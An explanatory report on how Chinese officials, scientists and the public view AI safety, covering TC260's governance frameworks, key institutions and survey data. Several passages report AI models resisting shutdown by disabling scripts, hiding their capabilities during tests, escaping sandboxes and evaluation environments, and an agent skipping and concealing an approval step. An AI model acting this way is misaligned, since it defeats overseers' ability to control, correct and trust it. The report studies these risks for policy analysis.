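# Chinese Public and Expert Views of AI Safety, and How Chinese Scientists Work with Foreign Peers

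## Who discusses AI safety in China, and in what words

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through error, malicious use or loss of human control. In China, the people who discuss it are mostly university scientists, researchers at state-backed laboratories and officials who write rules for the internet. Their views matter well beyond China because Chinese developers release advanced models for anyone in the world to download. At least seven developers now do so, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington.

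Foreign observers disagree about what these people mean by "safety". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2024) found growing evidence that China shares the Western worry about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, answered that the Chinese state puts political control first and that claims of convergence should be treated with caution.

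### The word anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers usually use "safety" for the absence of accidental harm and "security" for protection against enemies, so a translator must choose between two meanings that the Chinese writer did not have to separate.

In a speech on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's biggest AI event of the year, President Xi Jinping asked how *anquan* can be guaranteed when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English text, Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, translates *anquan* as "security" ("How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?"). Xi (2026), *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System*, a machine translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism,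 translates it as "safety" (the sentence ends with "how is safety to be guaranteed?").

Suppose an algorithm decides which patients a hospital treats first. A safety concern would be that it makes a fatal mistake nobody intended, which testing and a doctor who can overrule it would help prevent. Security would involve keeping out intruders who might tamper with the system or steal the records. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, found the official choice of "security" only mildly interesting, since Chinese policy documents switch between the translations "safety" and "security" without much logic. That is probably right, which makes the English word in an official translation poor evidence of what a Chinese official fears.

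Officials also use *anquan* to mean keeping forbidden content away from the public, a sense that neither "safety" nor "security" captures well. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published requirements for chatbots and other generative AI. The drafters' English title uses "security", but translators at Georgetown University chose "safety" for their version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), because they thought the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems. Much of the text, however, is about content. Companies must reject a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of it is "illegal and unhealthy information". They must also guard against 31 listed risks, some of which would be familiar anywhere, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data. Other rules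 are more particular to China, such as those on how a model handles questions about the country's political system and history.

The China Media Project found that the follow-up standards of 2025 put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of their list of risks, including "undermining national unity and social stability". Article 2 of the 2015 National Security Law, as quoted by the online dictionary Decoding China, defines state security to include freedom from threats to the state's power to govern. Under that definition, a chatbot that weakens the party's hold on opinion is a state security problem.

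In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which some foreign analysts read as a promise to guard against catastrophic risks. Ten of the 17 had also worked on the content standards, and the China Media Project infers from this that the pledge, like the standards, probably puts political security first. That inference seems too quick, because a company that wants to sell a chatbot in China has good reason to help write the content rules, whatever it thinks about runaway AI. TC260's 2024 requirements even tell providers to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. Still, the way TC260 handled these risks does favour the China Media Project's reading. Elmgren and Guest (2024) point out in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* that the clause was advice without any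 specific test attached, and that TC260 left the language on long-term risks out of its May 2024 draft for a more authoritative national standard.

Context often helps readers interpret *anquan*. In a major policy document in July 2024, the Communist Party's leadership called for an oversight system for AI *anquan*. Sheehan took this to refer to large-scale threats to the public, because the clause follows mentions of food and drug safety and biosafety, and because the document covers AI-generated content in a separate section. He still could not tell which threats the leaders meant.

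"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控), which usually appears with *anquan* in official phrases, is similarly ambiguous. According to Sheehan, officials used it in the 2010s for a vague idea of state control over AI technology. In the early 2020s they began to speak explicitly of human control over AI, and they now also apply the word to industrial systems. In his Shanghai speech, Xi called for better measures against "loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, described this as his first known mention of such a risk specific to AI. Sheehan found it a striking way to end the speech, but warned that Chinese officials have also used the phrase for factory systems that go wrong.

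### Terms that Chinese and foreign experts share

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Experts worry mainly about misuse and loss of control of these models. Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Developers can counter misuse by refusing dangerous requests and checking who their customers are, but these measures don't help much if the system itself evades supervision. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, cite developers' reports of models that deceived people to reach a goal, feigned agreement with human values or got around oversight. In mid-2025 they judged the evidence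 for catastrophic risks inconclusive but growing.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Elmgren and Guest note that the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean AGI but translates most literally as "general-purpose AI". A Chinese plan that seems to promise human-level AI may therefore refer to versatile software of a kind that already exists.

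A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. When a developer publishes them, the model has open weights, and anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot take it back. Chinese officials usually say "open source", as Xi did in Shanghai, although strictly that term implies releasing more than the weights.

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I and unofficial talks between experts Track II. Track II participants may report to their governments but cannot commit them to anything. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, hold a Track II dialogue on AI and international security, which had reached its tenth round by mid-2024.

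### The institutions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI, and its main online censor. Companies need to pass its review before offering generative AI products to the public. They deal with the agency weekly and sometimes daily, according to *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a report by the podcast The Cognitive Revolution on a two-week trip. The host did not name the people he met. TC260 writes technical standards in this field and, under the CAC's guidance, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, an official classification of AI risks with advice on managing them.

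The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry that the CAC regulates. Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has tested AI systems since 2018 and manages an alliance of AI companies and research institutions. CAICT has found serious risks in Chinese models but anonymises most of the results it reports, as the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding noted in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, published in his newsletter ChinAI.

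The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, has a less prominent role. One of its research institutes helped draft TC260's 2024 requirements, and ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* lists the ministry among the affiliations of that report's four authors. The ministry is separate from the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence service, whose Chinese name contains the word *anquan*.

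Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institution led by the computer scientist Zhou Bowen, is among the country's most prolific producers of technical safety research, according to Sheehan. Beijing has two institutes with similar names. The city and the science ministry fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which develops large models and holds a prestigious annual conference where Chinese and foreign scientists have discussed safety. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appears to test Chinese models for dangers.

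Several of the people foreigners meet most often work at Tsinghua University, also in Beijing. Andrew Yao heads the university's College of AI and has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Xue Lan, who advises the government on technology policy, leads an institute for the international governance of AI. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads the centre that holds the dialogue with Brookings.

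Professors are prominent in this list because of how Chinese policy is made. Sheehan writes that senior academics sit on the government's advisory bodies and have a stronger voice there than their American peers, while Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able than American executives to shape public debate. China also lacks the independent nonprofits from which much of the Western field grew, The Cognitive Revolution reports, and universities do the equivalent work. University presidents are generally party officials, according to Singer and colleagues. A Chinese scientist who warns about AI therefore usually does so from inside the system, which gives the warning a better chance of reaching officials but makes it harder for outsiders to know what the scientist has left unsaid.

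The model companies fall roughly into large technology groups, such as Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei, and younger firms, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Some also help write the rules they must follow. Baidu, Zhipu AI and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei are listed among the drafters of TC260's 2024 requirements, along with Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua.

### Concordia AI, a source that takes part

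English-language readers depend heavily on one organisation, Concordia AI, for what they know about AI safety discussions in China. It describes itself as a "Beijing-based social enterprise" for AI safety and governance. It publishes a recurring report called *State of AI Safety in China*, a database of Chinese research papers, and a newsletter called *AI Safety in China*, which came out about every two weeks in autumn 2026.

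Concordia also takes part in many of the events it covers. Its founder, Brian Tse, spoke at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, in 2024. According to Oxford Martin AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*, a profile from an Oxford research programme, one staff member works on Track II dialogues and UN engagement and has helped write the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. In July 2024 Concordia AI hosted a safety forum at the World AI Conference with leading Chinese and foreign scientists. It held another in 2026 and sent an invitation to it with its newsletter item about Xi's appearance that year. Two days later, at the same conference, Concordia launched a new version of its platform for measuring the risks of frontier models. One newsletter issue, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), came out late partly because the staff had been busy at the Paris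 AI summit.

The organisation also advocates a position. In a *Time* opinion piece, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, its founder, Tse, argued against using China's supposed indifference to AI safety as an excuse for American haste.

Readers have no particular reason to distrust Concordia's summaries of regulations and speeches, which anyone who reads Chinese can check against the originals. More care is needed with its judgments of momentum, such as a claim that officials now take some risk more seriously, because Concordia works to bring that change about. Other sources that agree with Concordia are not always independent of it. Elmgren and Guest used its publications as one starting point in their search for relevant Chinese institutions, and The Cognitive Revolution took its figures on the growth of Chinese safety research from Concordia's database.

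### Dates

- 2017: the Chinese government publishes its national AI plan, the New Generation AI Development Plan.
- Late 2010s: a small group of Chinese scientists voices the first concerns about catastrophic risks, by the dating of Singer and colleagues. Sheehan puts the start at around 2020.
- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on the risks of frontier AI, at a summit in the United Kingdom.
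- February 2025: Chinese institutions launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the country's counterpart to the state-backed AI safety institutes abroad.
- 17 July 2026: President Xi speaks at the World AI Conference, the first time he has attended in person.

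## The two levels of risk: applications and frontier development

At a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit on 10 February 2025, Fu Ying answered a question about how people in China view the risks of AI. She said most of them see safety on two levels. One is the use of AI, which brings application risks such as fraud, data leaks, faulty decisions and lost jobs. The other is the development of AI, where the technology's growing capability creates frontier development risks, including large-scale misuse and loss of control. The fullest record of her answer is *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a summary from CISS, the Tsinghua centre she leads.

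On applications, Fu said AI was spreading quickly through Chinese finance, city management, health care and research, followed by urgent demand for rules and technical fixes. She cited the 2017 national AI plan, which called for safe, controllable and sustainable progress. Since then, she said, the government has drawn on its experience with internet law to issue AI rules that balance innovation against risk, and companies specialising in AI safety have appeared.

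On development, she cited the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, in which China called for a system to test and evaluate AI by level of risk. She also cited the Bletchley Declaration and a China-led UN General Assembly resolution of July 2024 that more than 140 countries supported. She added that China closely follows international discussions of AGI risks and that its scientists broadly agree with their foreign peers on safety.

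The policies on the applications list are domestic and many are binding, while those on the development list are all diplomatic. The UN resolution is hardly about danger, since its subject is cooperation in building countries' AI capacity. Fu named no Chinese rule on what a developer must check before it trains a more capable model. Eleven days later, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025) gave the development level a vaguer name, "future AI risks and international cooperation". The article also describes China as following discussions of the risks of "generative AI", where the Paris summary refers to AGI. That may be an editor's change, but it makes the concern sound much more ordinary.

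Fu added a third concern, geopolitical interference. She said American efforts to block China's technological progress had damaged the atmosphere for cooperation just when the technology was advancing fastest. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together, but that machines were more likely to gain the upper hand if countries used advanced AI against each other. Geopolitical interference is an obstacle to managing AI's harms, and Fu's account of it conveniently blames Washington. Her argument still has merit, because two rivals who each fear falling behind have less reason to stop and test.

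Fu, a former vice foreign minister, was speaking to foreign politicians and scientists, so she had good reason to stress agreement. Her claim about "most people" was an impression, and she cited no survey to support it. Official documents written largely for Chinese readers are better evidence of whether the government thinks in these terms.

### Three classes in the official framework

The most useful of these documents is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 has published three versions, in September of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and none is binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng describes the latest version as a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products.

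In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the drafters sort risks into three classes:

- Inherent risks are flaws in the technology, including its models, algorithms, data and computing equipment.
- Application risks arise when people use AI wrongly, carelessly or maliciously, or when an AI product fails in use.
- Derivative risks are wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 includes the possibility that AI escapes human control.

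TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* used a simpler scheme, looking for risks "from two perspectives: the technology itself and its application". Wen says the framework first addressed derivative risks in version 2.0. However, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, sorts the contents of version 1.0 into all three classes, with lost jobs and self-aware AI under derivative risks. The two accounts are compatible if TC260 already listed such risks in 2024 and only later gave them their own class.

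Fu's two levels don't match TC260's scheme. Fu separated the use of AI from the development of more capable AI, while TC260 sorts risks by where the harm originates: in a technical flaw, in the way people use a system, or in its effects on society. A model that deceives its testers has a technical flaw, so TC260 lists such deception as an inherent risk, alongside invented facts and biased training data, although the danger grows with the model's capability.

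The framework does cover Fu's third concern. TC260 lists supply chains under computing infrastructure, as one of the inherent risks, a class that also includes hallucination. It accuses "individual countries", a reference to the United States, of using export controls and technological monopolies to cut off chips, software and services.

### Loss of control in versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0

In 2024 TC260 treated loss of control as a future possibility. The drafters could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control, according to the summary in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

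Version 2.0, published a year later, added a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence as the cause of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. TC260 also adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that this principle concerns threats to human survival.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that in Version 2.0 TC260 also called for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision, and for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. TC260 covered misuse in more detail too. It warned that terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and told developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. Hong Yanqing, a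 professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes.

By September 2026 TC260 was describing some of this behaviour as already reported. Under inherent risks, 3.0 cites industry reports of models that kept working after an order to shut down, sometimes by changing or disabling the shutdown script. In other reports, models recognised that they were in a test and hid what they could do or had done, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

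TC260 names no companies, but the last case closely resembles an incident of July 2026. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent escaped from its evaluation environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These reports also show a limit of one-click control, one of the remedies of 2025. It is not much use if the model can disable the script behind the button, so the mechanism needs to be somewhere the model cannot reach.

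TC260 makes the boldest statement in 3.0 in the preface, where it states as fact that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. People might then have less and less time to check each new system before the next one arrives. TC260 leaves open whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human foresight and control, and asks for attention and vigilance.

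Smaller changes fit the same pattern. In version 1.0, TC260 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals. Version 3.0 adds risks to the survival and development of humanity. It also adds a call for research into agreed rules for catastrophic AI risks, though the same sentence makes promoting AI innovation "the first priority".

### Grading risks, and an appendix for agents

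TC260 tells regulators to grade AI risks and match their measures to the grade, which depends on the system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. TC260 introduced these factors in version 2.0 of its framework and, ten days after publishing it, invited organisations to help draft a formal standard. The state media report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (CNR, 2026) lists a stronger emphasis on grading among the main changes in version 3.0, which has an appendix on the subject.

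Two of the three factors concern how a model is used, so the scheme suits application risks better than those of frontier development. A model that helps a hospital decide whom to treat first would score high for its setting even if it were not very intelligent. A far more capable model still being tested in a laboratory has no customers, so its grade would have to depend mostly on its intelligence. Yet some of the incidents TC260 describes took place in tests. To identify a dangerous model before its release, regulators would need to let intelligence alone raise the grade.

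The appendix on agents is the longest of the three in 3.0, at nine pages in the Chinese text. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as running programs, sending messages or making purchases. In the main text, TC260 lists four problems with agents: they may have too much access, misunderstand or abandon their goal, use tools that an attacker has corrupted, or work from a distorted memory, which attackers can also contaminate or steal. Wen says agents need special attention because their actions in virtual space now affect the real world.

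The CAC and other bodies had already issued joint guidelines on agents in May 2026. Under these, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. Given the other risks listed, the phrase probably refers more to malfunctions in daily use than to a struggle between AI and humanity, but the measures could help against both.

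### One agent, two levels, three classes

Suppose a wholesaler of medical supplies gives an AI agent access to its email, stock records and payment system. The table sorts several things that could go wrong by Fu's levels and TC260's classes. TC260 does not use this example, and some of the placements are debatable.

| What happens | Level | Class in Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a stock figure and orders the wrong goods | Application | Inherent: hallucination |
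| An email contains hidden instructions, and the agent pays a fraudster | Application | Inherent (injection attack) and application (hijacked goal) |
| The agent has access to salary files it doesn't need, and leaks them | Application | Application: excessive permissions |
| The wholesaler dismisses its purchasing clerks | Application | Derivative: effects on society |
| A criminal with little skill uses a similar agent to attack hundreds of firms | Frontier development | Application: spread of cyberattack capability |
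| To finish an order on time, the agent gets round the approval step and conceals it | Frontier development | Inherent: unexpected behaviour |
| The agent copies itself to outside servers, and nobody can stop it | Frontier development | Derivative: escape from human control |

Each of TC260's classes (inherent, application and derivative risks) contains risks from both levels. Readers can therefore learn very little about how much the framework's drafters worry about frontier AI by counting the risks in each class.

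The approval step is the most debatable case. If the agent skips it because a programmer forgot to make it compulsory, this is an ordinary software fault, and a compulsory second signature would fix it. If the agent looks for a weakness in the signature software to complete the order, the same fix may fail, and may do so more often as models improve. TC260 lists a similar case under application risks, in which an agent with a legitimate task forms the intention to attack another system and does so by itself.

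Fu's distinction between the two levels of risk is weakest for agents, because a frontier development risk can become an application risk as soon as a company installs an agent. A regulator who only wants safe products therefore has a practical reason to study deception, shutdown and escape.

### How much weight each level receives

The clearest official-sounding answer comes from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. In November 2025 it published a 58-page report that ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, meaning roughly how far the technology behind the risk has developed. AI Safety in China, the Concordia newsletter, summarised the ranking:

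| Priority | Kind of risk | CAICT's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| High | Risks that already appear in current systems (no examples given) | Severe and likely |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium-low | Self-aware AGI and loss of control | Very severe, but unlikely in the near term, with immature technology |
| Low | Uses still at the trial stage, or risks of limited scope | Little present harm |

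CAICT thus ranked chatbots that leak data above AI that escapes human control. This is defensible for a regulator with limited staff, because the leaks are happening now and companies know how to reduce them. But it gives a risk lower priority for being immature, even when people would need to prepare for that risk in advance. CAICT seems to have recognized this, since it also called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

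The ranking also depends on a judgment of likelihood made in 2025, before several of the incidents that worried TC260 in 2026. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around a testing sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. This is far less serious than humanity losing control of AI, but under CAICT's method, such evidence should rank at least some loss-of-control risks higher.

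The evidence on misuse is more mixed. CAICT published detailed tests of whether coding models would help with cyberattacks, but the newsletter found no discussion of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons in the report. Three days later, the central government's arms control white paper described the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals as increasingly prominent, but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters did not mention dangers from AI. The newsletter suggests that the government may simply have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had recently co-hosted.

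President Xi gave loss of control more prominence in July 2026. According to The Straits Times, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the authorities should watch the intrinsic and derivative risks of AI, two of TC260's three classes of risk. He also said AI should "always remain under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his call for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to secure that control.

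Two months later, almost the same list appeared in 3.0 under the principle of preventing loss of control. This is good evidence that officials treat Xi's words as an instruction, but weaker evidence that many of them had independently come to share the worry.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate. The memo still shows how far back the language goes. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned of AI becoming a "runaway wild horse" and said that humans must be able to press a stop button. But most of the official statements in the memo come from the United Nations, Davos and similar venues. This fits Fu's account, in which China discusses frontier development risks mainly in its diplomacy.

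The domestic launch of 3.0 had a different emphasis. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, told state media that current practice had gaps in routine testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards, and in coordination between fields such as data security and the protection of personal information. Neither he nor the other experts in the CNR report mentioned self-improving AI, so 3.0 came across there as a fairly technical update to product safety.

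Application risks may seem more pressing in China partly because Chinese developers have less experience of the dangers at the frontier. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Thorbecke thinks this reasoning is backwards, and on safety grounds she is surely right, because reaching a danger sooner is a poor way to prepare for it. Xu's remark is still plausible as an explanation of why Chinese developers are more concerned with applications.

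Economic policy has the same effect. The government wants AI used throughout the economy, and CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a separate report on safety governance in industry, presents safety as the core of a "development flywheel" that sustains growth. In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer judged that China gave more weight to the opportunities of development than to the risks, in both rhetoric and practice. Since then, Xi's speech and version 3.0 have changed the rhetoric more than the practice.

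### The missing level: political security

Fu's account leaves out the risk that AI will weaken the Communist Party's hold on power. Chinese officials constantly raise this risk, which they call a threat to political security. If it is the state's main concern, Fu's two levels, applications and frontier development, cover only the risks China is comfortable discussing with foreigners.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, strongly supported this objection in an essay of 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released 3.0. He warned that hostile use of AI could endanger China's political, institutional and ideological security (Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, 2026). His ministry reasons that AI can produce persuasive, human-seeming text so cheaply that an adversary could generate it on an industrial scale, which could threaten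 the party's leadership and governing position (summarised in Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026).

The rules for chatbots show the same priority. Under the 2025 standards, a company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The China Media Project examined sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standards had helped to write. Some tested whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a threat to state power, or the democratisation of Taiwan as an attack on national unity.

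The researchers then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The responses from Zhipu AI's and DeepSeek's models contained no recommendations and instead included praise for the government's work for ethnic minorities. The response from Alibaba's model included some programmes, along with government-sponsored initiatives. One question to three models is a very small test, but the answers were as expected from the sample questions. The China Media Project concludes from evidence like this that control for political ends comes first.

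This conclusion is hard to dispute where the law is concerned. Sheehan and Singer, who take China's interest in catastrophic risks seriously, agree that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of binding AI rules. TC260 completed standards in the year after version 1.0 that included rules for labelling AI-generated content, but most of what it has written about loss of control remains advice.

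The difference probably exists because a company can filter a chatbot's answers and still train a larger model next month, so the party can have political control without slowing development much. Serious precautions against frontier development risks might require a developer to delay a model or stop training it. Beijing has been hostile to that idea when it comes from abroad, and has dismissed some American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" intended to hold China back.

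But the objection goes too far if it implies that officials talk about catastrophic risks only to please foreigners. Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* that TC260 recognises both of the dangers that dominate the foreign debate, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Thorbecke reads the English edition of 3.0 as a sign that it was "clearly aimed for Western audiences", but TC260 had also published the two earlier versions in English.

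Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. They noted that TC260 released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, and that the first version had already led to new domestic standards. Their argument also applies to 3.0, which TC260 released at the same annual event.

Even Chen's essay was only partly about ideology. According to The Straits Times, he also warned that advanced American AI could seriously endanger China's vital information systems, citing Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. That is a frontier development risk, and Western governments have the same fear about their own power grids and hospitals. In China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), his main demand is a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, which could cover both deepfakes and cyberattacks.

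For a party that cares so much about control, political security and safety from runaway AI are compatible goals. Sheehan and Singer note that an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. This gives the party a selfish reason to take loss of control seriously, which may prove more durable than a diplomatic one. But that reason does not apply to a powerful AI that obeys the party perfectly, which the China Media Project regards as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

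## What surveys of the Chinese public find

Fu Ying cited no survey when she told her Paris audience how most people in China see AI safety, but pollsters have asked the Chinese public about AI since at least 2019. Most of their questions concern issues at the level of applications, namely trust, usefulness and jobs. A few concern human survival or loss of control. Chinese respondents are less worried than Americans about nearly all of these issues, though the gap on human survival is smaller than one would expect from the figures on trust.

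Nearly all the pollsters recruited people online, so their Chinese respondents are internet users, and probably younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole.

### Trust, excitement and use

The polling company Ipsos has run an annual international survey on AI since 2022. In that first year, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share in any country polled. The American figure was 35 per cent, according to Corvino and Li (2024), in *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*

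By spring 2025 the Chinese share had risen by nine points, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics. That would put it at about 87 per cent. Germany's share also grew, by twelve points, and France's by ten, both from much lower levels. More than 80 per cent of Chinese respondents expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and 78 per cent thought it would save them time, against 56 per cent worldwide. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half in each country said AI products made them nervous.

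The latest round of Ipsos' survey, *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), found that 83 per cent of Chinese respondents were excited about AI. Yet 79 per cent said they use AI tools without always trusting them, a higher share than in any other Asia-Pacific market Ipsos compared.

That seems at odds with the starkest comparison between China and the United States, in Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). Edelman, a public relations firm, surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries between 17 and 27 October 2025 and found that 87 per cent of people in China trust AI, against 32 per cent in the United States.

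The wording of the questions helps reconcile the two Chinese results. Edelman asked "How much do you trust the below technology?" and counted any answer of six or more on a nine-point scale as trust. Someone who finds a chatbot useful but still checks its answers could easily choose six or seven and also tell Ipsos that they don't always trust it.

The table gives some of Edelman's other results, in per cent.

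| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI | 87 | 32 |
| Embrace the growing use of AI | 54 | 17 |
| Reject the growing use of AI | 10 | 49 |
| Expect generative AI to leave "people like me" behind: poorest quarter | 36 | 65 |
| Expect generative AI to leave "people like me" behind: richest quarter | 21 | 47 |
| Think business leaders are not fully honest about job cuts | 39 | 70 |
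| Trust scientists or AI researchers to tell the truth about generative AI | 87 | 53 |
| Employees who use AI at work at least weekly | 60 | 37 |

The poorest quarter of Chinese respondents were less afraid of being left behind than the richest quarter of Americans. In China, trust was almost the same among people under 35 (88 per cent) and those over 54 (86 per cent), whereas in the United States it fell from 40 per cent in the youngest group to 23 per cent in the oldest. Professors do most of the public warning about AI in China, so if Edelman's figure for scientists is right, their audience is inclined to believe them.

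Only a little over half of Chinese respondents said they embrace the growing use of AI. About another third trust the technology but are lukewarm about its spread or don't know what they think of it.

In Edelman's survey, 85 per cent of Chinese respondents who trust AI agreed that generative AI "is being forced upon me whether I want it or not", compared with 48 per cent of Americans who trust AI. Chinese respondents who both trust AI and agreed with the statement make up roughly three quarters of the whole Chinese sample. Perhaps many of them feel they have little choice and are content with the result, or perhaps some tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster offers. In either case, the finding that 87 per cent trust AI does not show that the same share consent to it.

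In a larger study, Chinese respondents were also wary of AI but gave some of the highest scores on trust, acceptance, excitement and optimism, according to the accounting firm KPMG's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The University of Melbourne led the study in collaboration with KPMG. The researchers surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024, according to the university's release of the same title.

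In the Melbourne survey, 93 per cent of Chinese employees said they use AI at work, against 58 per cent worldwide. The Chinese figure is far above Edelman's 60 per cent for weekly use, no doubt partly because it also counts occasional users. Stanford HAI also warns that the Melbourne survey was online and can over-represent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, although the differences between countries remain after the researchers control for age and education. It is fairly safe to conclude that Chinese employees use AI at work more than employees worldwide, but I would be cautious about the exact figure.

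### Human survival and loss of control

People's trust in AI products is weak evidence of how they view the risks of frontier AI development. Someone may trust a translation app and still fear what a much more capable system could do. The best recent evidence on such fears comes from a study of military AI.

For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch had Ipsos survey 1,000 people in each of nine places, including China, Taiwan and the United States, between 28 January and 2 March 2026. They registered their design before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results. To learn whether general views of AI shape views of its military use, they included four statements about AI's risks and four about its benefits. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

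Two of the risk statements are close to worries about frontier AI. One is "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity." The other is "As AI increasingly takes over decision-making, we risk losing control over our lives." The table shows average agreement with these two statements and with one about mass unemployment, as well as the average for the four benefits.

| Sample | Existential threat | Losing control over our lives | Widespread unemployment | Benefits of AI |
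|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5.65 | 5.31 | 5.47 | 4.25 |
| United Kingdom | 5.60 | 5.34 | 5.36 | 4.37 |
| United States | 5.59 | 5.27 | 5.23 | 4.55 |
| Finland | 5.54 | 4.74 | 4.94 | 4.11 |
| Spain | 5.40 | 5.19 | 5.34 | 4.69 |
| Taiwan | 5.33 | 5.11 | 5.29 | 5.00 |
| Germany | 5.03 | 5.05 | 4.49 | 4.25 |
| China | 4.89 | 4.20 | 4.67 | 5.24 |
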